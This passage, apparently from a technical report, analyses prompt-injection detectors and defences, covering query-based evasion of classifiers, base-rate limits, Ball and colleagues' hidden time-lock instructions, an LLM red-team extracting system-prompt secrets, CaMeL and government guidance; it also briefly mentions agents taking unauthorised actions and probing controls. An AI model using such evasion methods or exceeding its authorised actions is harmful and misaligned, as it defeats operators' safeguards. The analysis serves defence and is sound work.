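A defender's simplest response is to return less information. Yao varied what three image detectors revealed and measured how often they then classified an edited image as the type the attacker had chosen.

| Detector | All scores | One score | Top label | Yes or no | Yes, no or abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 100% | 91% | 75% | 100% | 0% |
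| Two-layer | 100% | 93% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Off-the-shelf | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested | 9% |

Returning only yes or no did not stop the attacks. Letting the detector abstain did, but this changes both what the attacker learns and what counts as success, because uncertain images are no longer accepted. An email filter could likewise hold uncertain messages for review, though it would also hold some harmless ones. Yao does not claim that abstention makes the detectors robust. Images are easier to optimise than text, so attackers writing emails under the same restrictions would probably have lower success rates.

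Rounding the scores withholds only part of the information. The three scores from the earlier example, 0.97, 0.91 and 0.64, become 1.0, 0.9 and 0.6 when rounded to one decimal, so the attacker can still see progress. Yao confirms that scores of limited precision can be enough to build a useful copy.

When a detector has a secret setting, such as a randomly chosen set of features, Yao also gives a limit on what a number of replies can reveal. Suppose every setting is equally likely and no single input gets past more than a share $\rho$ of them. If each reply has $M$ possible values, an attacker's chance of success after $q$ queries is at most

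$$M^q \rho$$

If $\rho$ is one in a million, the attack's chance of success is at most 0.1% after ten yes-or-no replies. After 20, the formula gives a limit above 1, which guarantees nothing, though the attack may still fail. If the replies are scores rounded to two decimals, with 101 possible values, the limit passes 1 after only three replies.

A random threshold can help the attacker by revealing more about the scores. Suppose an operator replaces a fixed threshold of 0.5 with one drawn afresh for each message between 0.4 and 0.6. Under the fixed threshold, the detector always blocks two injections that score 0.58 and 0.52, so the attacker cannot tell which scores lower. Under the random one, the first passes in 10% of attempts and the second in 40%, so the attacker can find out by sending each several times. An injection that scores 0.3 always passes under either rule. Drawing the threshold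 once and keeping it avoids this leak. The attacker's test copy may then have a different threshold from the victim's, so the attacker has to aim for a lower score to leave a margin.

Rate limits and monitoring target the attacker's search for an attack that works. Davies and colleagues found that their attack was hard to stop in any single interaction but raised many flags during the search, and they recommend looking for patterns across interactions. This approach suits jailbreaks, where the search usually runs on the provider's own service. Someone preparing an indirect injection can run the search on a downloaded classifier, where nobody monitors the flags, and send the victim only the finished email. If the attacker runs the search on a commercial product instead, the vendor might notice, but would have to act before knowing who the victim is.

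### Secrecy and the known design

A private detector, with its own training data and undisclosed scores, makes it harder for attackers to test their inputs in advance, but it can't detect a difference that isn't in the text. Yao proves that, even for the best possible detector, the acceptance rate for genuine inputs can exceed the rate for the attacker's best inputs by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they never overlap. If attackers can bring their emails to within a distance of 0.1 from ordinary business mail, any detector, private or not, that reads only the email and passes 99% of ordinary mail must pass at least 89% of theirs.

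Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except the key. A random 128-bit key makes this possible because any one guess has only a 1 in $2^{128}$ chance of being right. By Yao's formula, even 100 yes-or-no replies would leave the attacker with at most a one in 268 million chance of success. A detector's secret parts don't give this protection, because a polite request to update payment details may score below the threshold for nearly any choice of threshold and training data, so $\rho$ is large from the start.

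OpenAI gives a practical reason for secrecy in a post on protecting its Atlas browser from prompt injection. The company trains an automated attacker to find injections before outsiders do, and lets it read the browser agent's reasoning, which users cannot see. OpenAI calls this an "asymmetric advantage" that raises the odds of staying ahead of attackers. The advantage lasts only while the reasoning stays private and the company fixes what it finds.

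The two positions conflict less than they seem to. According to NIST, researchers have repeatedly published defences tested against weak attackers, only for stronger attacks to break them. NIST says the main reason to study attackers with full knowledge is to test defences in the worst case. OpenAI's internal attacker is a step toward such testing, since it has more information than an outsider would. An operator can keep a detector's scores and thresholds private, which takes little effort, and still measure its detection rate against testers who have both.

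## What a probabilistic detector can guarantee

The share of a detector's alarms that are real depends heavily on how common attacks are. Suppose an assistant reads a million documents, 100 of which contain injections. A detector that catches 95% of injections and flags 1% of harmless documents raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so less than 1% of its alarms are real.

### When attacks are rare

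If $\pi$ is the share of documents that contain an injection, the share of alarms that are real is

$$P(\text{injection} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi) \cdot \mathrm{FPR}}$$

The table applies this formula to five detectors that read the same million documents.

| TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
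| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 1% | 100 | 9,999 | 1.0% |
| 42.54% | 0.1% | 43 | 1,000 | 4.1% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 48.7% |

Because nearly all the documents are harmless, lowering the false positive rate changes the last column a great deal, while catching every injection instead of 95% barely changes it. The third row uses the rates that MULI achieved on toxic prompts. A detector with those rates would raise about a tenth as many alarms as the one in the first row, but it would miss 57 of the 100 injections.

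*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this problem for intrusion detection systems, which search a computer network's logs for signs of a break-in. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, both for people with a disease and people without it. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of having it. The base-rate fallacy is the common mistake of ignoring how rare the disease is and expecting a figure near 99%.

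Axelsson then imagines a small network that produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. He thought a security officer seeing so many false alarms would soon ignore every alarm. *Intrusion Detection* (Beznosov, 2012) quotes his later conclusion that the ability to suppress false alarms, not to recognise intrusions, limits how well such a system performs.

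A false positive rate this low is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.01%, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. Biswas used 399 harmless prompts, so even if none of them had triggered an alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as 0.7%.

How much the false alarms matter depends on what the software does with flagged documents. If an employee spends one minute on each of the first detector's 10,094 alarms, the review takes 168 hours. If the assistant instead summarises flagged documents without access to its tools, the restriction makes little difference for most of the 9,999 harmless ones.

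The share of documents that contain injections also changes over time. If a mass campaign increases the number of injections from 100 to 10,000 in a million documents, the first detector produces 9,500 true alarms and 9,900 false ones, so about half of its alarms are real. An alarm is therefore much stronger evidence of an injection during a mass campaign than when one attacker sends a single carefully written email.

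Similarly, a document that passes the detector looks safe mostly because attacks are rare. Of the 989,906 documents that the first detector passes, five contain injections, or about one in 198,000. Even without a detector, only one in 10,000 documents would contain an injection. The one-in-198,000 figure also assumes that future injections will resemble those used to measure the detection rate.

### Repeated attempts

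An attacker can usually try more than once. If a detector stops each attempt with probability 0.99 and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets past it is

$$1 - 0.99^n$$

If a detector stops 99% of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one gets past it is 10% for ten attempts, 63% for 100 and 95% for 300. With a detector that stops 99.9%, the chance reaches 63% after 1,000 attempts. The model may still ignore an injection that gets past the detector.

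The formula can overstate the danger. Most classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so an attacker who sends a blocked email 100 times is blocked 100 times. Small changes to the email may not help if the detector reacts to something all the versions share. In the extreme case, where each attacker's attempts either all pass or all fail, the chance of success stays at 1% regardless of the number of attempts.

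It can also understate the danger, because attackers learn. Suppose an attacker's first attempt has a 1% chance of passing, and the feedback from each attempt adds one percentage point to the chance for the next. After 20 attempts, the chance that at least one has passed is about 90%, compared with 18% if each attempt's chance had stayed at 1%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the attacker's query budget matters when the defences outside the model are switched off. The most robust model tested, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% at the largest budget of 320.

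The first success also matters more than later ones because the attacker can then send the same injection to other companies that use the same assistant and detector. Each of those attempts has more than a 1% chance of working.

The attacker's chance of success also depends on how the operator responds to an alarm. If the first alarm locks the attacker out permanently, the attacker has to pass on the first attempt, and the chance of that stays at 1%. A permanent lockout is realistic when the attacker needs a verified account, but less so for email, where a new address costs almost nothing. It does not help if the attacker rehearses on a private copy of the detector.

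### An average is not a worst case

A true positive rate is an average over some collection of attacks $D$:

$$\mathrm{TPR} = P_{x \sim D}\big(s(x) \ge t\big)$$

A security boundary has to stop every attack that works on the model, so every such attack $x$ would need a score $s(x)$ that reaches the threshold $t$. A detector that misses one attack in 10,000 has a true positive rate of 99.99%, but it fails as a boundary once an attacker finds the attack it misses.

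If a detector catches all 3,000 attacks in a random test sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 0.1% of attacks drawn the same way. More testing does not make this kind of bound apply to real attackers, because they look for inputs the detector misses instead of drawing at random from the tester's collection.

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* uses the example of a battery to distinguish safety from security. Safety concerns how often the battery fails in ordinary use, while security concerns the worst case, which here means how easily an adversary can make it fail from a distance. According to the same report, formal worst-case guarantees for machine learning exist only for small models in toy settings. So in most cases, a defence makes an attack take more effort and resources but doesn't rule it out.

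### Tramèr's link between detection and classification

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting one kind of attack is only slightly easier than building a model that resists it, even though a detector only has to notice that something is wrong.

Tramèr considers an attacker who slightly alters an input, such as a photograph, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. A robust classifier must still give the right label. A robust detector may give the right label or reject the altered input, but it must accept and correctly label the original. Tramèr shows how to turn any detector that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ into a classifier that is robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$.

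Suppose a detector either rejects or correctly labels any photograph changed by up to 8 brightness levels per pixel, and an attacker changes a photograph by up to 4. The new classifier first runs the detector. If the detector accepts the altered photograph, the classifier uses the detector's label, which is correct. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches all images within 4 levels of the altered one until it finds one the detector accepts, then uses that image's label.

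The search always finds an image, because the original photograph is within 4 levels and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most 4 + 4 = 8 levels from the original. The detector is robust at that distance, so the label it gives must be right.

This classifier would be far too slow to use because it searches an enormous number of images, so the theorem does not show that robust detection is impossible. It does give a way to check claims about detectors. A detector with 90% accuracy against changes of 8 levels on a standard image collection would imply that a classifier with 90% accuracy against changes of 4 levels exists, but the best known classifier managed about 79%. Tramèr examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any known. Later tests completely broke many of these detectors.

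The proof works for any measure of distance in which a detour is never shorter than the direct route, including the number of tokens an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. If an assistant that classifies spam could correctly label or reject every message with up to 20 such edits, someone could in principle build a slow spam classifier that correctly labels every message with up to 10 edits.

Prompt injection does not usually fit these assumptions. The attacker may add whole paragraphs, and most assistants write answers that have no single correct label. Tramèr's result therefore sets no limit on the detectors described here. It still suggests caution when a small detector appears to solve a problem that researchers have not solved by making models themselves more resistant.

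### A limit on filters that are faster than the model

Ball and colleagues use cryptography to prove a different kind of limit. A time-lock puzzle is a message that its sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a long computation. One version requires squaring a number repeatedly. Each step depends on the result of the last, so extra computers do not speed it up.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful instruction in an innocent-looking prompt. Ordinary writing involves many arbitrary choices, such as whether an email begins with "Hello" or "Hi". Someone can store a message in an email by making these choices according to a code, and the email still reads like any other. In the proof, the stored message is the locked puzzle. The language model recovers it from the wording, spends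 the time needed to open it and follows the instruction inside. A filter that runs much faster than the model cannot open the puzzle or even distinguish these prompts from innocent ones.

The theorem depends on four conditions:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved.
- The filter must be much faster than the model.
- Innocent prompts must be varied enough to contain many arbitrary choices.
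- The model must be one that Ball and colleagues constructed for the purpose.

Ball and colleagues defend the second condition by pointing out that an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter in the model's place. The fourth condition is the most restrictive, because no ordinary assistant looks for time-lock puzzles in the wording of an email. The theorem therefore shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but not that real injections are undetectable. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model is contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses sometimes become real ones. Their example is a 2016 theft of more than \$60 million from a program on the Ethereum network, which exploited a flaw that had once seemed purely theoretical.

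The theorem covers small external scorers such as GPT-2 and DeBERTa. It does not cover a detector that reads the assistant's own logits or hidden states, because such a detector uses the results of the model's computation. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety cannot come from filters outside a model's internals. This conclusion is broader than a proof about one special model can support, but it agrees with the practical finding that text that looks harmless to a small classifier may still work as an attack on a large model.

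Two further theorems assume instead that the model and the attacker share a secret key, or that the model has a public key the attacker can use. In either case, even a filter with much more computing time cannot recognise the harmful prompts. Both theorems concern a model built to cooperate with attackers, which most prompt injection does not involve.

The paper also covers filters that check the model's output instead of its input. It describes cases where no efficient filter can separate harmful outputs from safe ones, even if it runs for longer than the model. These cases require harm that is hard to recognise, such as a flaw in a complicated business plan. Ball and colleagues note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

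### Checking the output for known secrets

Ordinary program code can easily recognise a password in a chatbot's reply. Such a check is an enforced control, because its result does not depend on a model's judgement. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) compared such a check with defences that rely on a model. The team included staff of Swept AI, which sells security testing for AI systems.

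The target was a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with three secrets in its system prompt. A second LLM attacked it with direct injections, playing a user who wanted to extract the secrets. In each round, the attacker wrote ten prompts, saw the replies and developed the most successful prompts further. Deep and colleagues scored each leak from 0 to 1 and considered a defence broken at 0.9, or nearly complete disclosure. They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence and two that combined several defences. The table gives the results for the six defences used alone.

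| Defence | Round in which it broke |
|---|---|
| Input screening by fixed patterns and an LLM classifier | 39 |
| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 |
| Tags that mark the user's text as data | 84 |
| Instructions that rank the system prompt above the user | 247 |
| Security rules before and after the other instructions | 277 |
| Output check in program code | Did not break in 500 |

Input screening, the only defence in this list that detects attacks, broke first. The attacker usually spent many rounds achieving almost nothing and then obtained the secrets in a single round. The defence that lasted until round 277 had a worst score of only 0.05 after 25 rounds. A short test would therefore have badly underestimated the risk, and so would a calculation that assumed every attempt had the same chance of success.

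The output check blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would total 30,000.

The perfect result depends largely on how Deep and colleagues counted leaks. The check and the scoring program both looked for exact matches with the system prompt, so a reply that spelled out a secret with spaces between the letters, encoded it or described it indirectly could have passed the check without counting as a leak. They acknowledge that both programs miss such replies. The experiment therefore confirms that the check did what its code specified, but information about the secrets could still have leaked. Deep and colleagues also do not report how often the check blocked harmless replies.

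Even so, the check provides a guarantee that no detector in the earlier sections can provide. If the code is correct and every reply passes through it, no reply will contain a listed string word for word, whatever the attacker writes.

This works because the program has a complete list of what to look for, and a random access code should never appear in a reply to a user. Actions are harder to judge. Whether a change to a supplier's payment details is allowed depends on who asked for it and what the company has agreed, not on the text of the tool call. Private information in a user's email is also hard to judge, because nobody has listed it in advance and the user may have good reason to send it to someone.

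Keeping a secret away from the model protects it more reliably. Deep and colleagues recommend storing credentials in a separate service that acts on the model's requests. The model then cannot reveal a password, even in code, because the password was never in its input.

### How CaMeL limits what an injection can do

To control actions as strictly as the output check controls strings, a program must track where the contents of each tool call came from. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduces CaMeL, a system that does this.

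In CaMeL, a model first writes a plan based only on the user's request, before it has read any untrusted text. The plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python, which ordinary software runs. When a step needs information from an email or a web page, a second model, which has no access to tools, extracts it. The software records where each piece of information came from and checks these records against the operator's rules before every tool call.

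Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the latest invoice to Ana in accounts. The plan has three steps: find the invoice, look up Ana's address in the company directory, and send the file. The invoice contains an injected instruction to send the file to an outside address instead. The plan already exists, so the injection cannot add a step to it. If the injection got the outside address into the recipient field, a rule that accepts recipients only from the user or the directory would block the call. The outcome does not depend on how harmless the injection looks or how a classifier would score it.

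*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach on a computer or network. If the sandbox allows email, an injected instruction can still send data out by email. CaMeL checks each message separately, taking into account where its contents came from.

These restrictions make an assistant less useful for some tasks. If the employee asks it to do whatever a client requests in her latest email, nobody can write the plan before reading the email. If the employee wants to write to an address that appears only in an invoice, the rule about recipients blocks a legitimate message unless the software asks for confirmation. An enforced control can therefore cause false alarms too, but the operator can predict them by reading the rule. Someone also has to write these rules for every tool and revise them when the work changes.

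The guarantee depends on the quality of the software and its rules. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that some Python features, such as those that let a program inspect and change itself, make a plan's behaviour hard to verify before it runs, and argues that they prevent strong guarantees about where information flows.

CaMeL also does little about the invoice email described at the start, because that attack needs no forbidden tool call. The user wants a summary, the plan produces one, and the summary includes the false instruction to change the supplier's payment details. The payment system could still prevent the loss by refusing any change to a supplier's account until an employee confirms it by calling a phone number already on file. This would work even if the attacker controlled the entire summary, provided the employee makes the call.

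### What official guidance recommends

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre gives similar advice. He regards an LLM as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges. He advises developers to assume that an attacker who reaches the model gains direct access to its tools, and to limit the damage with safeguards that do not rely on an LLM. He warns against products that claim to stop prompt injection and against filters that look for known malicious phrases, since attackers can rephrase them in endless ways. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of an LLM.

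He also passes on a simple rule from a discussion between Willison and another developer. When an LLM processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then do only what the company would let the stranger do. This gives strong protection, but The Record reports that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". Much of an email assistant's value comes from acting on messages from people who have no privileges.

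In May 2026, the Centre and its counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States published guidance on agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, organisations should give an agent the least access it needs for the shortest time, start with small, clearly defined tasks, and never grant unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems.

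The Centre added interim advice in August, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the Centre told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework. For riskier uses, it recommends sandboxes, network rules that allow only approved connections, short-lived credentials and a way to stop the agent immediately. It also warns that agents may find weaknesses in these controls, so operators have to test and monitor them.

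### Detectors as one layer

A detector can still be useful as one part of a wider defence, if the system remains safe enough when the detector fails. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* recommends defence in depth, which means protecting every layer of a system, from the model's training to the hardware.

At its simplest, a probabilistic detector can stop attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Suppose 1,000 such injections reach an assistant in a year and the model would follow 10% of them. If a detector catches 95% of the injections, and is just as likely to catch the ones that would work, the expected number of successful attacks falls from 100 to five. A small classifier can do this with a few milliseconds of computation per message. The benefit is largest where enforced controls are weakest, such as when an injection tries to put false statements in a summary.

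A detector also makes attacks more expensive. If each attempt costs $c$ and independently succeeds with probability $p$, a success costs $c/p$ on average. A detector that stops 99% of attempts that would otherwise all succeed raises this cost a hundredfold, for example from one cent to one dollar. A scam that earns ten cents per victim would then lose money, but an invoice fraud worth thousands would still be profitable.

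Alarms are more informative when combined with other evidence. The detector in the first example raised 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones. Suppose that an enforced control later blocks a tool call in 20% of the cases with a real injection and in 0.1% of the harmless ones. Among the flagged documents, 19 with real injections and about ten harmless ones would then lead to a blocked call, so about two thirds of the blocked cases would be real injections. An employee can examine these 29 cases much more easily than all 10,094 alarms. David C recommends monitoring failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an injection, and the failures may reveal them early.

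Adding more detectors helps less when they miss the same attacks. If two detectors each miss 5% of attacks and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attacks pass both. If both rely on the same suspicious words, an attack without those words passes both, and the combined miss rate may be close to 5%. If each also flags 1% of harmless texts, together they may flag up to 2%.

Deep and colleagues offer some evidence for layering different kinds of defence. When they combined all their defences except the output check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10, too low to include a complete secret. Each of those defences had broken when used alone. The combination held up much better in a test of the same length, though it was not proved secure.

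### When the detector is unavailable

A detector can also fail by not running. When this happens, NeMo Guardrails lets requests through, which engineers call failing open. NVIDIA states that a failed connection, a timeout or an error response will cause this. The library logs the failure but returns no error to the application, so users and developers may not notice.

Averages also hide this risk. A detector that stops 99% of attacks when it is running and is unavailable 1% of the time stops about 98% overall. But an attacker who can overload the detector's server, or who knows that it is down, can attack while no detector is running.

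The alternative is to fail closed and block every request until the detector is working again. An outage then stops the whole service, which gives an attacker another way to cause harm. As a compromise, an operator can let the assistant keep answering questions during an outage while program code disables its tools. NVIDIA advises operators to monitor whether the detector is available and to combine it with checks that do not call an external service.
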